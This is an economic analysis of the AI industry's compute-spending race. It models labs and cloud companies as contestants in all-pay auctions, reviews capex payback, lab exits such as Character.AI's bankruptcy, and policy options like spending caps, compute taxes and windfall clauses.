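Equal contestants in an all-pay auction expect no profit from the contest, but the cloud companies' profits have so far risen. The operating margin of AWS rose from about 35% to 39% in a year, and Amazon as a whole had its highest margin ever, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft's operating profit rose by 21%.

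Meta comes closest to the prediction. Its operating profit fell by 37% to $13.0 billion because of $9.9 billion in legal costs. Without them, profit would have grown by about 11% while revenue grew by 26%, so Meta's other expenses are taking up a growing share of its revenue.

Current profits may look better than later ones because of how companies account for servers. A company spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use it, instead of subtracting it all from profit at purchase. The yearly charge is called depreciation. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex and subtracted only $8.4 billion in depreciation.

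We can estimate the depreciation still to come. About 65% of Alphabet's recent infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, or about $33 billion a quarter. A year of purchases at this rate would add $5.6 billion to depreciation in each later quarter over the six-year life that Alphabet uses. If the equipment lasted only three years, it would add $11.1 billion, as much as Google Cloud's entire operating profit today. Some of these servers are for Search, and revenue will grow in the meantime, so this does not necessarily mean losses, but present margins are weak evidence that the spending will be profitable.

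High profits also do not prove that a company gains from the contest. With Search growing more slowly, Alphabet resembles the company in the auction section that has a business to defend. It could report high profits every year and still be poorer than it would have been without chatbots.

### A payback calculation

How much must a data centre earn to be worth building? Suppose a company spends $100 billion, of which $65 billion goes on servers and networking and $35 billion on buildings and power equipment. This is the split Alphabet reported for the third quarter. The buildings last 20 years, and investors want a return of 8% a year. To recover an investment of I over n years, with equal payments at the end of each year and a required return of r, the company needs

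I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

a year. For the buildings this comes to $3.6 billion. For the servers it comes to $14.1 billion a year if they last six years and $25.2 billion if they last three.

| In billions of dollars a year | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| To recover the cost of the servers | 14.1 | 25.2 |
| To recover the cost of the buildings | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total after running costs | 17.6 | 28.8 |
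| Revenue needed if running costs take 40% of it | 29 | 48 |

Halving the servers' life raises the required revenue by about 63%. The increase is less than 100% because the company keeps the buildings and can earn a return elsewhere on the money it recovers sooner.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $338 billion in 2025. At the rates in the table, they need about $99 billion of extra revenue a year to break even on that spending if servers last six years, or $162 billion if they last three. Their annualized cloud revenue rose by $157 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 spending therefore looks profitable if servers last six years and roughly break-even if they last three.

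This comparison is rough. Part of the 2025 spending replaced old equipment or paid for warehouses and Search, so the cloud businesses did not have to recover all of it. But some of the extra revenue came from data centres built earlier, and some from one-time sales of TPU systems.

The three companies expect to spend about $590 billion in 2026, which would raise the target to $173 billion of additional annual revenue if servers last six years, or $283 billion if they last three. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in 2027, and Microsoft expects Azure to grow by 49% to 50% in the coming quarter. If AWS grew by 40% and Azure by 50% over the next year, Google Cloud would have to grow by 27% to reach the lower figure and by 117% to reach the higher one, which is slightly more than its recent growth of 103%.

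The chips' true lifetime is disputed. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* relies partly on an anonymous Google engineer, who thought that heavily used chips would fail within three years. It also calculates that a three-year-old Nvidia H100 costs about five times as much per unit of output as the newest generation of chip at the time. Old chips would then not be worth running if new ones were plentiful. In a shortage, their owners can still rent them out, and the rise in chip rents in early 2026 suggests that they did.

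How much servers have to earn in their first year depends on prices as well as physical lifetime. If servers last six years but their income falls by 25% a year as better ones arrive, they have to earn $24.2 billion in the first year, almost as much as servers that last three years at steady prices. The industry could therefore be right in its accounts about how long chips work but too optimistic about what they will earn.

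Even a good result here would apply only to the cloud companies. Much of their revenue comes from labs, and some of the labs' money comes from investors. If the labs never earned enough to cover their contracts, the clouds could recover their costs while the industry as a whole lost money. The draft paper cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that by 2030 AI companies will be $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. The paper raises this figure to more than $1.5 trillion to allow for shorter chip lives. The estimate dates from September 2025, before most of the growth shown in the table of cloud revenue, so it probably underestimates demand. It also predates most of the new spending.

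### Waste and transfers

Rent dissipation includes everything the contestants spend, but some of that spending becomes someone else's profit and so is not a cost to society.

Nvidia receives the largest share of this profit. In its latest quarter, reported in November, it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its revenue two quarters earlier as $81.6 billion. About $56 of every $100 that a cloud company pays Nvidia becomes profit after tax, and the rest pays for factories, memory, engineers and taxes.

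If all the equipment in the $100 billion example above came from a supplier with Nvidia's margin, about $37 billion would be a transfer to that supplier's shareholders, and at most $63 billion would use up labour, materials and energy. At the same share, two equal labs that spend a combined 1,000 on a prize of 1,000 would gain nothing on balance, as the auction model predicts, but their suppliers would gain 370. The real share transferred is probably lower, because Google and Amazon design many of their own chips and ordinary server parts have much lower margins than Nvidia's processors.

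A race can increase the money transferred to chip makers more than it increases waste. While chip factories are running at full capacity, companies that bid against each other mainly raise the price of chips and get no more of them in total. In the longer run, high profits lead chip makers to build more factories, and the extra spending then uses up real resources. The transfer can also start a second contest, in which rivals who want a share of Nvidia's profit spend money on their own chip designs, some of which will fail.

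Customers receive a transfer too if competition pushes prices below cost. Sequoia Capital's essay, by its partner David Cahn, describes the cloud companies' spending as effectively a subsidy to start-ups, which can build on cheap models without bearing the risk of the data centres. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* is more critical of low prices, arguing that companies understate chip costs by depreciating the chips too slowly, use the apparent profit to win business customers at low prices, and will keep those customers later because switching is hard. If so, the customers would be paying back the subsidy for years.

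Some of the remaining resources are also put to good use. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 ran models for customers, who presumably benefited. Waste is most likely in the other half, where several labs pay for similar experiments and keep the results private, and in any data centre that opens after demand for it has gone. No published figure separates these costs from useful research, so the share of capex that society loses to the contest is unknown.

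### Would a lone company build more slowly?

Cahn treats the dispute about capex as one about speed. In his thought experiment, the owner of the world's only AI company builds slowly. A believer in AI should worry about building too early, because chips improve so fast that a data centre designed today may be poorly suited to future models. Cahn asks what companies will do with clusters of 25,000 and 50,000 chips once everyone has clusters of 100,000. He also suggests that overbuilding may be a defence that keeps smaller companies out, because only companies that can survive large write-offs dare to compete at this scale.

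Meta's plans illustrate the argument. The company expects Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that happens, then without rivals Meta could wait a year and serve the same users with a tenth of the compute. It is buying compute now, presumably because it fears those users would choose another company's AI in the meantime.

Jassy came close to accepting Cahn's description. He said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He spoke of an opportunity arriving all at once and did not cite rivals as the reason.

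The opposing argument is that capacity is short, so building more slowly would mean turning away paying customers. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, in October. Sellers like to talk about strong demand, but they have also acted on it at their own expense. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Alphabet rents extra capacity from other companies at prices that reduce its own margin, which a company that had overbuilt would not do. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) notes that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Late deliveries caused the shortfall, and Microsoft had not decided to spend less.

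Both arguments can be correct. A shortage among customers today does not prove that a lone company would build as fast, because a monopolist with too many customers can raise its prices instead. A monopolist would do that in any industry, and economists do not usually call the extra output that competition brings a waste. Cahn's comparison therefore shows that rivalry speeds up construction, but it does not show that the faster pace is too fast, because it does not compare that pace with the one that would be best for companies and customers together.

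The compute shortage is ambiguous in the same way, because some of the customers who cannot get enough compute are labs trying to outdo each other. If every lab agreed to halve its experiments, the shortage might disappear without any user noticing for a while.

### How to tell a contest from a demand boom

The best evidence would be an event that changed one company's spending for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft's late deliveries are a small example. If its competitors build to serve customers, they should take on some of the customers Microsoft could not serve and spend at least as much as before. If they build mainly to keep up with Microsoft, they should be willing to spend a little less. Amazon and Alphabet left their plans unchanged and Meta raised the bottom of its range, which fits the customer explanation slightly better. But the $5 billion involved is less than 1% of what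 the four companies spend in a year, and they had settled most of their 2026 orders by then. A refused planning permit or a failed share sale at one company would be a better test if it delayed tens of billions of dollars in spending.

Without such events, a researcher could compare each company's budget changes with its own new orders, chip rents and its rivals' earlier budget changes. If budgets still followed rivals' earlier changes after allowing for orders and chip rents, that would be evidence of a contest. A purely statistical answer would be fragile, because four companies over the 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 give only 60 observations, and every company hears the same news about AI at the same time.

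The labs' own choices may reveal more than the clouds' budgets. A lab that responds to customers should buy more inference capacity when usage rises, whereas a lab in a race should move compute from customers to research after a rival releases a better model, even if its own usage has not changed. Labs publish little about how they divide their compute.

Wang and Chen propose tests for a related question, whether AI is a financial bubble. The tests cover which companies depend on AI, whether expected profits support their prices, whether prices are growing explosively, how much hype there is, and whether capex pays back. In May 2026 they concluded that AI is a real technological revolution, but that some parts of the market look like bubbles, particularly the valuations of private labs and some speculative data-centre projects. They found the valuations of the large listed companies, which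 have substantial revenue, better supported.

In a bubble, investors pay more for a company than its future profits justify, which can happen even if the company has no rivals. In a contest such as an all-pay auction, two labs can together spend the prize's full value even if everyone values it correctly. The payback test is useful for studying both, but it can't distinguish between them. If the data centres of 2026 never earn back their cost, competition may have driven the companies to overspend, or they may all have overestimated demand for AI.

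## Labs that sold, merged or left

A contest that uses up its contestants' money should eventually drive some of them out. None of the five frontier labs has quit so far, but within five months in 2024, three start-ups that trained their own large models stopped trying to compete alone. One of them went bankrupt two years later.

### Three hiring deals

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 and released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. Ten months later Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues. According to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Microsoft hired almost the whole team. It also paid for a licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise not to sue over the hiring. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA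 greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million.

Adept built AI agents that operate office software. When its leaders left for Amazon, the company said that continuing with its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models" (AWSInsider, 2024). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for many products. *Amazon Onboards Adept* adds that Adept had also explored an outright sale to several companies, including Meta.

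Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate famous or invented characters, gave a different reason. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, it said that it had once needed to train its own models, but that "many more pre-trained models are now available". Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google.

| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
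| Date | 19 March 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 2 August 2024 |
| Who moved | almost the whole team | the chief executive, four other founders and some staff | both founders and 30 others |
| Payment | $650 million | not disclosed | enough to buy out existing investors |
| What the rest of the company did next | sold models to businesses | built agents on its existing models | kept its chatbots, relying more on other companies' models |

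### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Earlier in the year it had settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

*Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration. Compute cost Character.AI $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own foundation models, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

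Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company, opened the bidding for Character.ai's chatbot business at $10 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the bidder's backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for some of Character.ai's legal claims and a licence to some of its intellectual property. Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the sale to protect children's chat histories, and Character.ai says it will not transfer any accounts of users under 18. The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8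 December.

The two bids together equal about six months of the company's recent losses, and about a twentieth of its $1 billion valuation in 2023.

### A merger that kept a lab in the race

Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company, which listed its shares in June 2026. Musk wants to merge SpaceX with the carmaker Tesla by the end of the year, creating a company worth more than $3 trillion, according to Parekh (*AI*, 2026). He argues that the two could work together more closely on chip design, robotics and software, according to Rao and Hoffman (*SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*, 2026). In early November, committees at both companies were still studying the idea and had not agreed on any terms, according to EconoTimes (*Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms*, 2026).

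Neither merger counts as an exit, because the lab continues under a larger owner. Tesla would bring less spare cash than its size suggests, and for now Anthropic, a direct competitor, is a better source of money for Musk's lab. Tesla's free cash flow was about $1.5 billion in the third quarter, 王 reports, while Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's computing capacity is worth an average of about $3.7 billion a quarter, before SpaceX's costs.

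### Did the weakest leave first?

In a war of attrition with several labs, the labs that gain least from winning relative to their costs should leave almost at once. The timing of the 2024 deals fits this fairly well. Inflection gave up two years after its founding, and the other two soon followed. Two years is longer than the theory implies, but a lab needs some time to learn how it compares with its rivals.

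It is harder to use the theory to explain which labs left. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was unpopular, and the CMA ranked it tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024. But Inflection's latest model did about as well as many competitors' models on standard tests, and it cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones. Character.AI, which also left, ranked third on the CMA's list, ahead of Anthropic's Claude.

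The three companies had more similar finances. Adept did not want to spend its time raising money, Character.AI's compute cost far more than its customers paid, and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions to Pi were unlikely to pay for Inflection's future models. But it would be circular to call a lab weak because it ran out of money and then count its exit as evidence for the theory. A fair test would rank the labs beforehand, for instance by what investors expected each to earn.

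Few start-ups from that period are still at the frontier. The CMA read an unnamed company's internal documents, which mentioned Inflection alongside Adept, Anthropic, Character.AI and two image-generation companies, Midjourney and Stability. Of those six, only Anthropic is now among the five frontier labs.

### How many labs can the market hold?

The theory also predicts that the field will quickly shrink to one more than the number of places. We can't check this without knowing how many places there are. If Andy Jassy of Amazon is right that six to eight models will soon handle nearly all workloads, the field should shrink to seven to nine developers. There are about twelve notable developers, so several should already have left. But if only the five frontier labs count as contestants, there are more places than labs, and none has to leave.

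The absence of exits among the five since August 2024 is weak evidence. If each lab quit at a rate of one sixth a year, as in the earlier example of two equal labs, there would still be a 14% chance of no exit in 28 months. The evidence is weaker still because a list of frontier labs from 2026 leaves out any lab that fell behind before then.

### Did outside money prolong the contest?

Outside money almost certainly kept Character.AI going. It spent about $342 million on compute between January 2024 and August 2026. Even if it had matched its best month's revenue throughout, it would have taken in only $170 million. It had also raised $150 million in 2023 (Koebler 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Together, these sums wouldn't cover the compute, let alone wages. Google's licence fee probably covered much of the gap, paying for two more years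 of losses after the founders left.

Koebler also argues that many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's, and that the larger ones survive because they can raise new cash or, like Google and Meta, subsidise AI with advertising. The latest example of raising cash is Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, which Parekh calls the biggest ever. But investors fund the labs they expect to do well, so the survival of funded labs does not prove that the funding saved them.

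A rich backer did not keep Inflection in the contest. Microsoft had invested in the company and lent it money, but it already had a stake in OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had at least twelve times as many British web visits as Inflection's chatbot, Pi. A backer with stakes in two contestants can remove the weaker one by hiring its team, an option that the standard models do not include.

### What the losers got back

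Investors in Inflection and Character.AI did better than the loser in either contest model, who gets nothing. Microsoft said its payment was necessary to make Inflection's investors whole, according to Fortune (2024). Bloomberg Tax's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) reported that Character.AI's existing investors would have their shares bought out.

We can change the auction model to allow for this. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize of 1,000, and the loser recovers half of its bid by selling its team and technology. If F(x) is again the chance that the rival bids less than x, a bid of x breaks even when

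1,000 × F(x) − x + (x/2) × (1 − F(x)) = 0

which gives F(x) = x/(2,000 − x). The average bid rises from 500 to 614, because losing costs less. Together the labs spend 1,227 on average and recover 227, so they still use up the whole prize and expect no profit.

A fixed payment to the loser would instead lower the bids. Inflection's deal looks more like a refund, because making investors whole ties the payment to what they had put in. The comparison is loose, however, because the price of a research team probably depends more on its reputation than on its past spending.

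The prospect of a sale should also attract more entrants. A lab that must spend 150 for a 10% chance of winning 1,000 expects to lose 50, so it stays out. If it could sell itself for 100 after losing, it would expect to gain 40, so it would enter. Paid exits may therefore have opposite effects on the number of labs, since they encourage founders to start labs and also to leave sooner.

A start-up that waits too long may have little left to sell. The CMA noted that AI technology can quickly become obsolete without further development, so a team's knowledge can lose its value over time. Character.AI's fall in value between 2023 and 2026 fits this, although the loss of its founders must explain part of it.

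In the war of attrition between two labs that each value winning at 600, both would gain 300 if one paid the other 300 to leave on the first day. Such a payment is less attractive when there are more labs, because only one lab pays but every remaining lab benefits. Microsoft does not seem to have paid to get rid of a rival, since Pi put no significant pressure on its products and Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted neither Pi's users nor its brand.

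Microsoft mostly acquired people. Suleyman became head of its consumer AI division, and his former team continued its work there. Amazon likewise put Adept's founders in its artificial general intelligence team, according to a memo published by GeekWire. In a textbook war of attrition, a contestant that quits stops spending, but in these cases the start-ups' research moved to companies that could afford to spend much more on it.

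### What the competition authorities did

The CMA opened a formal inquiry into the Inflection deal in July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September. It decided that the deal was a merger under British law, even though Inflection still existed as a separate company. It reasoned that hiring a team with the relevant knowledge can be enough to count as a merger, because the team is the core of any business that develops AI models.

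It then concluded that the merger would not substantially reduce competition. Pi had few users and was not gaining many more. Competitors could easily copy its main selling point, an emotionally sensitive style of conversation, if customers came to value it. Business customers who had looked at Inflection's models saw no advantage over those of more established suppliers.

The CMA had to decide who the contestants were before it could review the deal. One legal test required the merged businesses to have at least a quarter of the market. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi together had less than 10% of British visits to the chatbots in the sample, but the CMA also counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which brought the total above 60%. The CMA also looked at Google's investment in Anthropic but, according to the law firm Weil, found that Google had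 no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, mainly because their supply and distribution agreements were not exclusive.

The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid merger disclosure rules, according to The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Microsoft denied choosing the structure to stop regulators from blocking the deal.

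Strict merger control could prolong a war of attrition, because a lab that cannot sell itself has less reason to leave. It could also stop the largest companies from acquiring research teams. The CMA did not have to weigh these effects against each other, because it thought Inflection was too weak a competitor to matter much.

### Attrition, failed products or lawsuits?

Lawsuits can't be the whole explanation for Character.AI's exit, which weakens the objection that these companies left because of bad products or legal trouble and that the contest had little to do with it. In 2025 Character.AI's monthly compute bill was almost twice its revenue in its best month ever, so it would have lost at least $4.7 million a month even with no legal or staff costs. Koebler reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without the legal problems. The lawsuits may still have scared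 off investors who could have rescued it.

Character.AI's bankruptcy looks like an ordinary business failure rather than a loss in a war of attrition, in which a company keeps paying only because a rival might leave first. By 2026 Character.AI was no longer training foundation models, and nothing in its accounts suggests that one competitor's exit would have saved it.

Inflection is harder to classify. If ChatGPT had disappeared in early 2024, most of its users would probably have gone to Google's Gemini or another larger chatbot, and few to Pi. That makes Pi a failed product, but the theory also predicts this for a lab far from the lead, which could win only after several rivals left. Adept's explanation fits attrition best. The company gave up its original plan before releasing a full version of its product, citing the fundraising that its foundation models would have required. The evidence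 for attrition among AI labs therefore comes mainly from one small company's account of its own decision.

### Followers with open-weight models

Labs that trail the leaders at low cost could keep the number of rivals from falling, no matter how many high-spending labs quit. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the best open-weight models, which are months behind the leading American ones. These companies use less compute than any of the five frontier labs.

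Such followers are very hard to outlast. With the same money, one that spends 5 a year can hold out 20 times as long as a lab that spends 100. The last high-spending lab would therefore still face competition, which makes outlasting the others less valuable. A lab that quits training can also keep its customers and run its products on someone else's model, as Character.AI did. Open-weight models reduce what a lab loses by quitting, so they should lead the weaker frontier labs to give up sooner.

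Followers may do less to reduce spending than to reduce the value of each lead. Suppose that having the best model is worth an extra 1,000 a year, and that followers catch up after six months. Each lead is then worth 500. If a new generation arrives every two years, two equal labs in an all-pay auction spend an average of 500 between them on each generation. If one arrives every six months, they compete for four leads in two years and spend an average of 2,000, as much as they would for a single lead that lasted the full two years. Followers would reduce this total only if their cheap models also forced the leader to lower its prices.

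*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, a 2025 draft, argued that open-weight models were approaching the quality of proprietary ones, and that the labs would soon compete mainly on how deeply they were built into customers' businesses. It expected AI capabilities to level off, but they have not. Its point about customers could still hold, since a company that has spent months connecting one lab's model to its software and training staff to use it may not switch to a cheaper model that is just as good. The leaders would then keep much of the prize even after followers caught up. However, many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice.

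The followers spend less partly because they copy the leaders. If the frontier labs dropped out, the followers would have to pay for more of their own experiments, and some might drop out too.

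## Caps, taxes, required safety spending and shared prizes

Governments might limit what each lab spends, tax compute, require safety work or allow mergers, and labs might agree to share the winnings. The two contest models make it possible to calculate the effect of each change separately. The next section covers agreements on the speed of development. Amounts are again illustrative, in billions of dollars.

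### Caps on spending

Suppose winning is worth 1,000 to one lab and 600 to the other. In the all-pay auction, they spend an average total of 480. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale worked out what happens if neither contestant may bid more than a fixed amount and a coin toss settles ties. They wrote about lobbyists but noted that limits on research spending could have the same effects.

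With a cap of 290, both labs bid 290. The weaker lab has an even chance of winning 600, so it expects to win 300 on average and gain 10 after subtracting its bid. Total spending rises from 480 to 580. The cap stops the stronger lab from outbidding its rival, so the weaker lab no longer has a reason to stay out.

| Cap on each lab | Total spending | Stronger lab wins | Stronger lab's profit | Weaker lab's profit |
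|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or above 300 | 480 | 70% | 400 | 0 |
| 290 | 580 | 50% | 210 | 10 |
| 240 | 480 | 50% | 260 | 60 |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 400 | 200 |

Only a cap below 240 lowers total spending. The stronger lab gains only from a cap below 100, so a leader should oppose most caps that a second-place lab would welcome. If the prizes are equal, a cap below half the prize always lowers spending, because two equal labs would otherwise spend the prize's full value between them.

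A cap can also bring in more contestants. Suppose four weaker labs, each of which would gain 600 by winning, face the stronger one. Without a cap, the five labs spend at most 480 in total. Under a cap of 115, a one-in-five chance of winning 600 is worth 120, so all five bid the maximum and total spending rises to 575. With only two labs, the same cap would have cut total spending to 230.

A regulator who doesn't know the labs' prizes has less reason to worry about this. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap always reduces expected spending, averaged over all the prizes the contestants might have. For example, suppose two labs both know both prizes, and each prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. A cap of 200 lowers average total spending from 278 to 229, although it raises total spending from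 326 to 400 when the prizes are 1,000 and 450.

The coin toss also affects the result in Che and Gale's model. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) changes the model so that the judge favours one side. In this version, tightening a cap that already binds always reduces average spending. Customers who preferred one company's products would have a similar effect in AI.

### Helping the lab that is behind

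A government might support a weaker lab to keep the market competitive. If that support raises the weaker lab's prize from 600 to 900, total spending rises from 480 to 855. The weaker lab now stays out only 10% of the time, and the stronger one spends 450 on average instead of 300.

Public investment could have this effect if it paid a third of the weaker lab's compute bill. Each dollar of compute would then cost the lab 67 cents, so it would compete as if its prize were 900. It would buy 405 of compute on average, and the government would pay 135 of that. Total compute would rise by 375, almost three times the subsidy. The weaker lab would win 45% of the time instead of 30%, but its expected profit would still be zero because it would spend all of its extra expected winnings on compute. The stronger lab's expected profit would fall from 400 to 100.

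This conclusion also holds in Kirkegaard's version with private prizes, at least if the labs are nearly equal.

### Taxes on compute

*Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein's 2006 comment on Che and Gale's article, replaces the strict cap with one that contestants can exceed at extra cost. Kaplan and Wettstein had in mind rules such as the luxury tax in American baseball, which teams pay if their wage bill passes a limit. In their model, total outlay stays the same on average, but less of it goes into bids.

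The same argument applies to a 25% tax on compute. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 600 to each. The lab with the larger budget still gets more compute, so both choose their budgets as before and spend an average of 600 in total, of which 480 buys compute and 120 is tax. The labs expected no profit before the tax and expect none afterwards, so the loss falls on their suppliers. If chip factories are running at full capacity, the tax may mainly lower the price of chips and leave the amount of compute unchanged.

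A 20% windfall tax on the prize, with no deduction for compute, would give the same averages. The labs would compete for 480 and spend all of it, and the winner would pay 120 in tax. But the government couldn't collect the tax until the race was over.

American politicians have proposed taxes of both kinds. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes taxes on data-centre electricity, computer equipment and windfall profits. Senator Ron Wyden released a draft bill in October for an excise tax on data-centre operators to help pay for assistance to workers (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Earlier ideas included an excise tax on the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Such a tax is close to the one in the example, because research and customer service both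 use electricity.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and use the revenue for work such as building homes and caring for children if AI caused mass unemployment. If the tax covered only tokens sold to customers, it would make winning less valuable but leave a lab's experiments untaxed. A lab might then move some compute from customers to research.

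Existing tax breaks have the opposite effect to a compute tax. If the government paid 20% of every lab's compute costs, two labs with prizes of 600 would still spend 600 of their own money but would buy 750 of compute. Ramzanali mentions sales-tax exemptions, lower property taxes and bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of an asset's cost immediately. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. Wyden's bill would end bonus depreciation and research tax credits for data centres.

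Ending these tax breaks could increase racing if the breaks mainly help the stronger lab. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax and have no immediate use for deductions. Suppose the stronger lab's prize is 1,000, its rival's is 600, and only the stronger lab gets the 20% break. Together they buy 444 of compute on average, and they would buy 480 if the break ended. However, cloud companies may pass on some of their tax savings to labs through lower rents, which would make the breaks less uneven.

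### Required safety spending

Suppose two labs again compete for a prize worth 600 to each, but each must spend 60 on safety to enter the race. A lab that enters and bids almost nothing wins only if its rival stays out. It breaks even if the rival stays out 10% of the time, because 10% of 600 is 60. In the symmetric equilibrium, each lab therefore enters 90% of the time. On average, the two labs together spend 108 on safety and 486 on racing, a total of 594. The requirement reduces racing spending by 114, slightly more than the labs spend on safety.

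The rule therefore seems to have no downside, since neither lab expected a profit anyway. But a stricter rule could harm society by discouraging both labs from developing the technology. If the requirement were 300, each lab would enter only half the time, so a quarter of the time nobody would develop it.

A rule could instead tie safety spending to the size of the project. If each lab had to spend 25 cents on safety for every dollar it spent on racing, the result would match the 25% tax, with 480 for racing and 120 for safety.

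A requirement that adds the same cost per unit of progress for every lab is less neutral, because it reduces an efficient lab's advantage. Suppose both labs value winning at 600, but a unit of progress costs one lab 0.6 and the other 1. If testing adds 0.4 per unit for each lab, progress falls by almost a quarter, but the labs' combined costs, including testing, rise from 360 to 429. Che and Gale's 2006 reply shows more generally that combined costs rise whenever a rule narrows the gap between the contestants.

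### Sharing the prize

A consolation prize reduces spending more than any other rule here. If the winner gets 400 and the loser gets 200, two equal labs compete only for the difference of 200. Together they spend 200 on average, instead of the 600 they would spend if the winner took everything, and each expects a profit of 200.

The arrangement works only if other labs stay out. With three equal labs, one would get nothing, so total spending would return to 600. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions with Two Heterogeneous Prizes* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a weaker third contestant stays out. In this example, the third lab must value first place at no more than 200 and second place at no more than 100.

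Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. If the winner in the example gave half of its 600 to charity, the labs would compete for 300 and spend only that much.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In the earlier example from that model, the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Suppose each team values a donated dollar at 80 cents, whoever donates it. If the winner must donate 45% of the prize, losing becomes acceptable enough that the leader can take full precautions without the second team trying to overtake it. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.91, and the second team's from 0.30 to 0.64.

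Even a leader that valued a donated dollar at only 40 cents would prefer some version of the clause to none. Bova and colleagues also found that teams usually gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more teams. In their version, the promise takes effect only if every team signs. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

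The result also depends on the assumption that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If the winner could keep most of its profits after an accident, it would gain less from the extra safety and might not want to give up 45% of the prize.

### If luck matters

The table compares the all-pay auction with a standard Tullock contest, in which luck helps decide the winner. It leaves out taxes and required safety work.

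| Prizes and rule | Racing cost if the highest spender wins | Racing cost if luck matters |
|---|---|---|
| 600 each, no rule | 600 | 300 |
| 600 each, 25% tax | 480 | 240 |
| 600 each, safety cost of 60 | 486 | 300 |
| 400 for first place, 200 for second | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 and 600, no rule | 480 | 375 |
| 1,000 and 600, cap of 290 | 580 | 375 |
| 1,000 and 600, cap of 200 | 400 | 346 |
| 1,000 and 900, no rule | 855 | 474 |

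The tax and the consolation prize reduce racing by the same proportion in both contests. Helping the weaker lab still raises spending, but by about a quarter instead of more than three quarters.

Two results fail in this Tullock contest. First, a cap never raises total spending. The stronger lab would spend only 234 without a cap, so a cap of 290 has no effect, and a cap below 234 reduces the total. Second, required safety spending no longer replaces spending on the race. Each of two equal labs expects a profit of 150 before the rule, so both can pay 60 for safety and still spend as much on the race as before.

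### If compute is useful anyway

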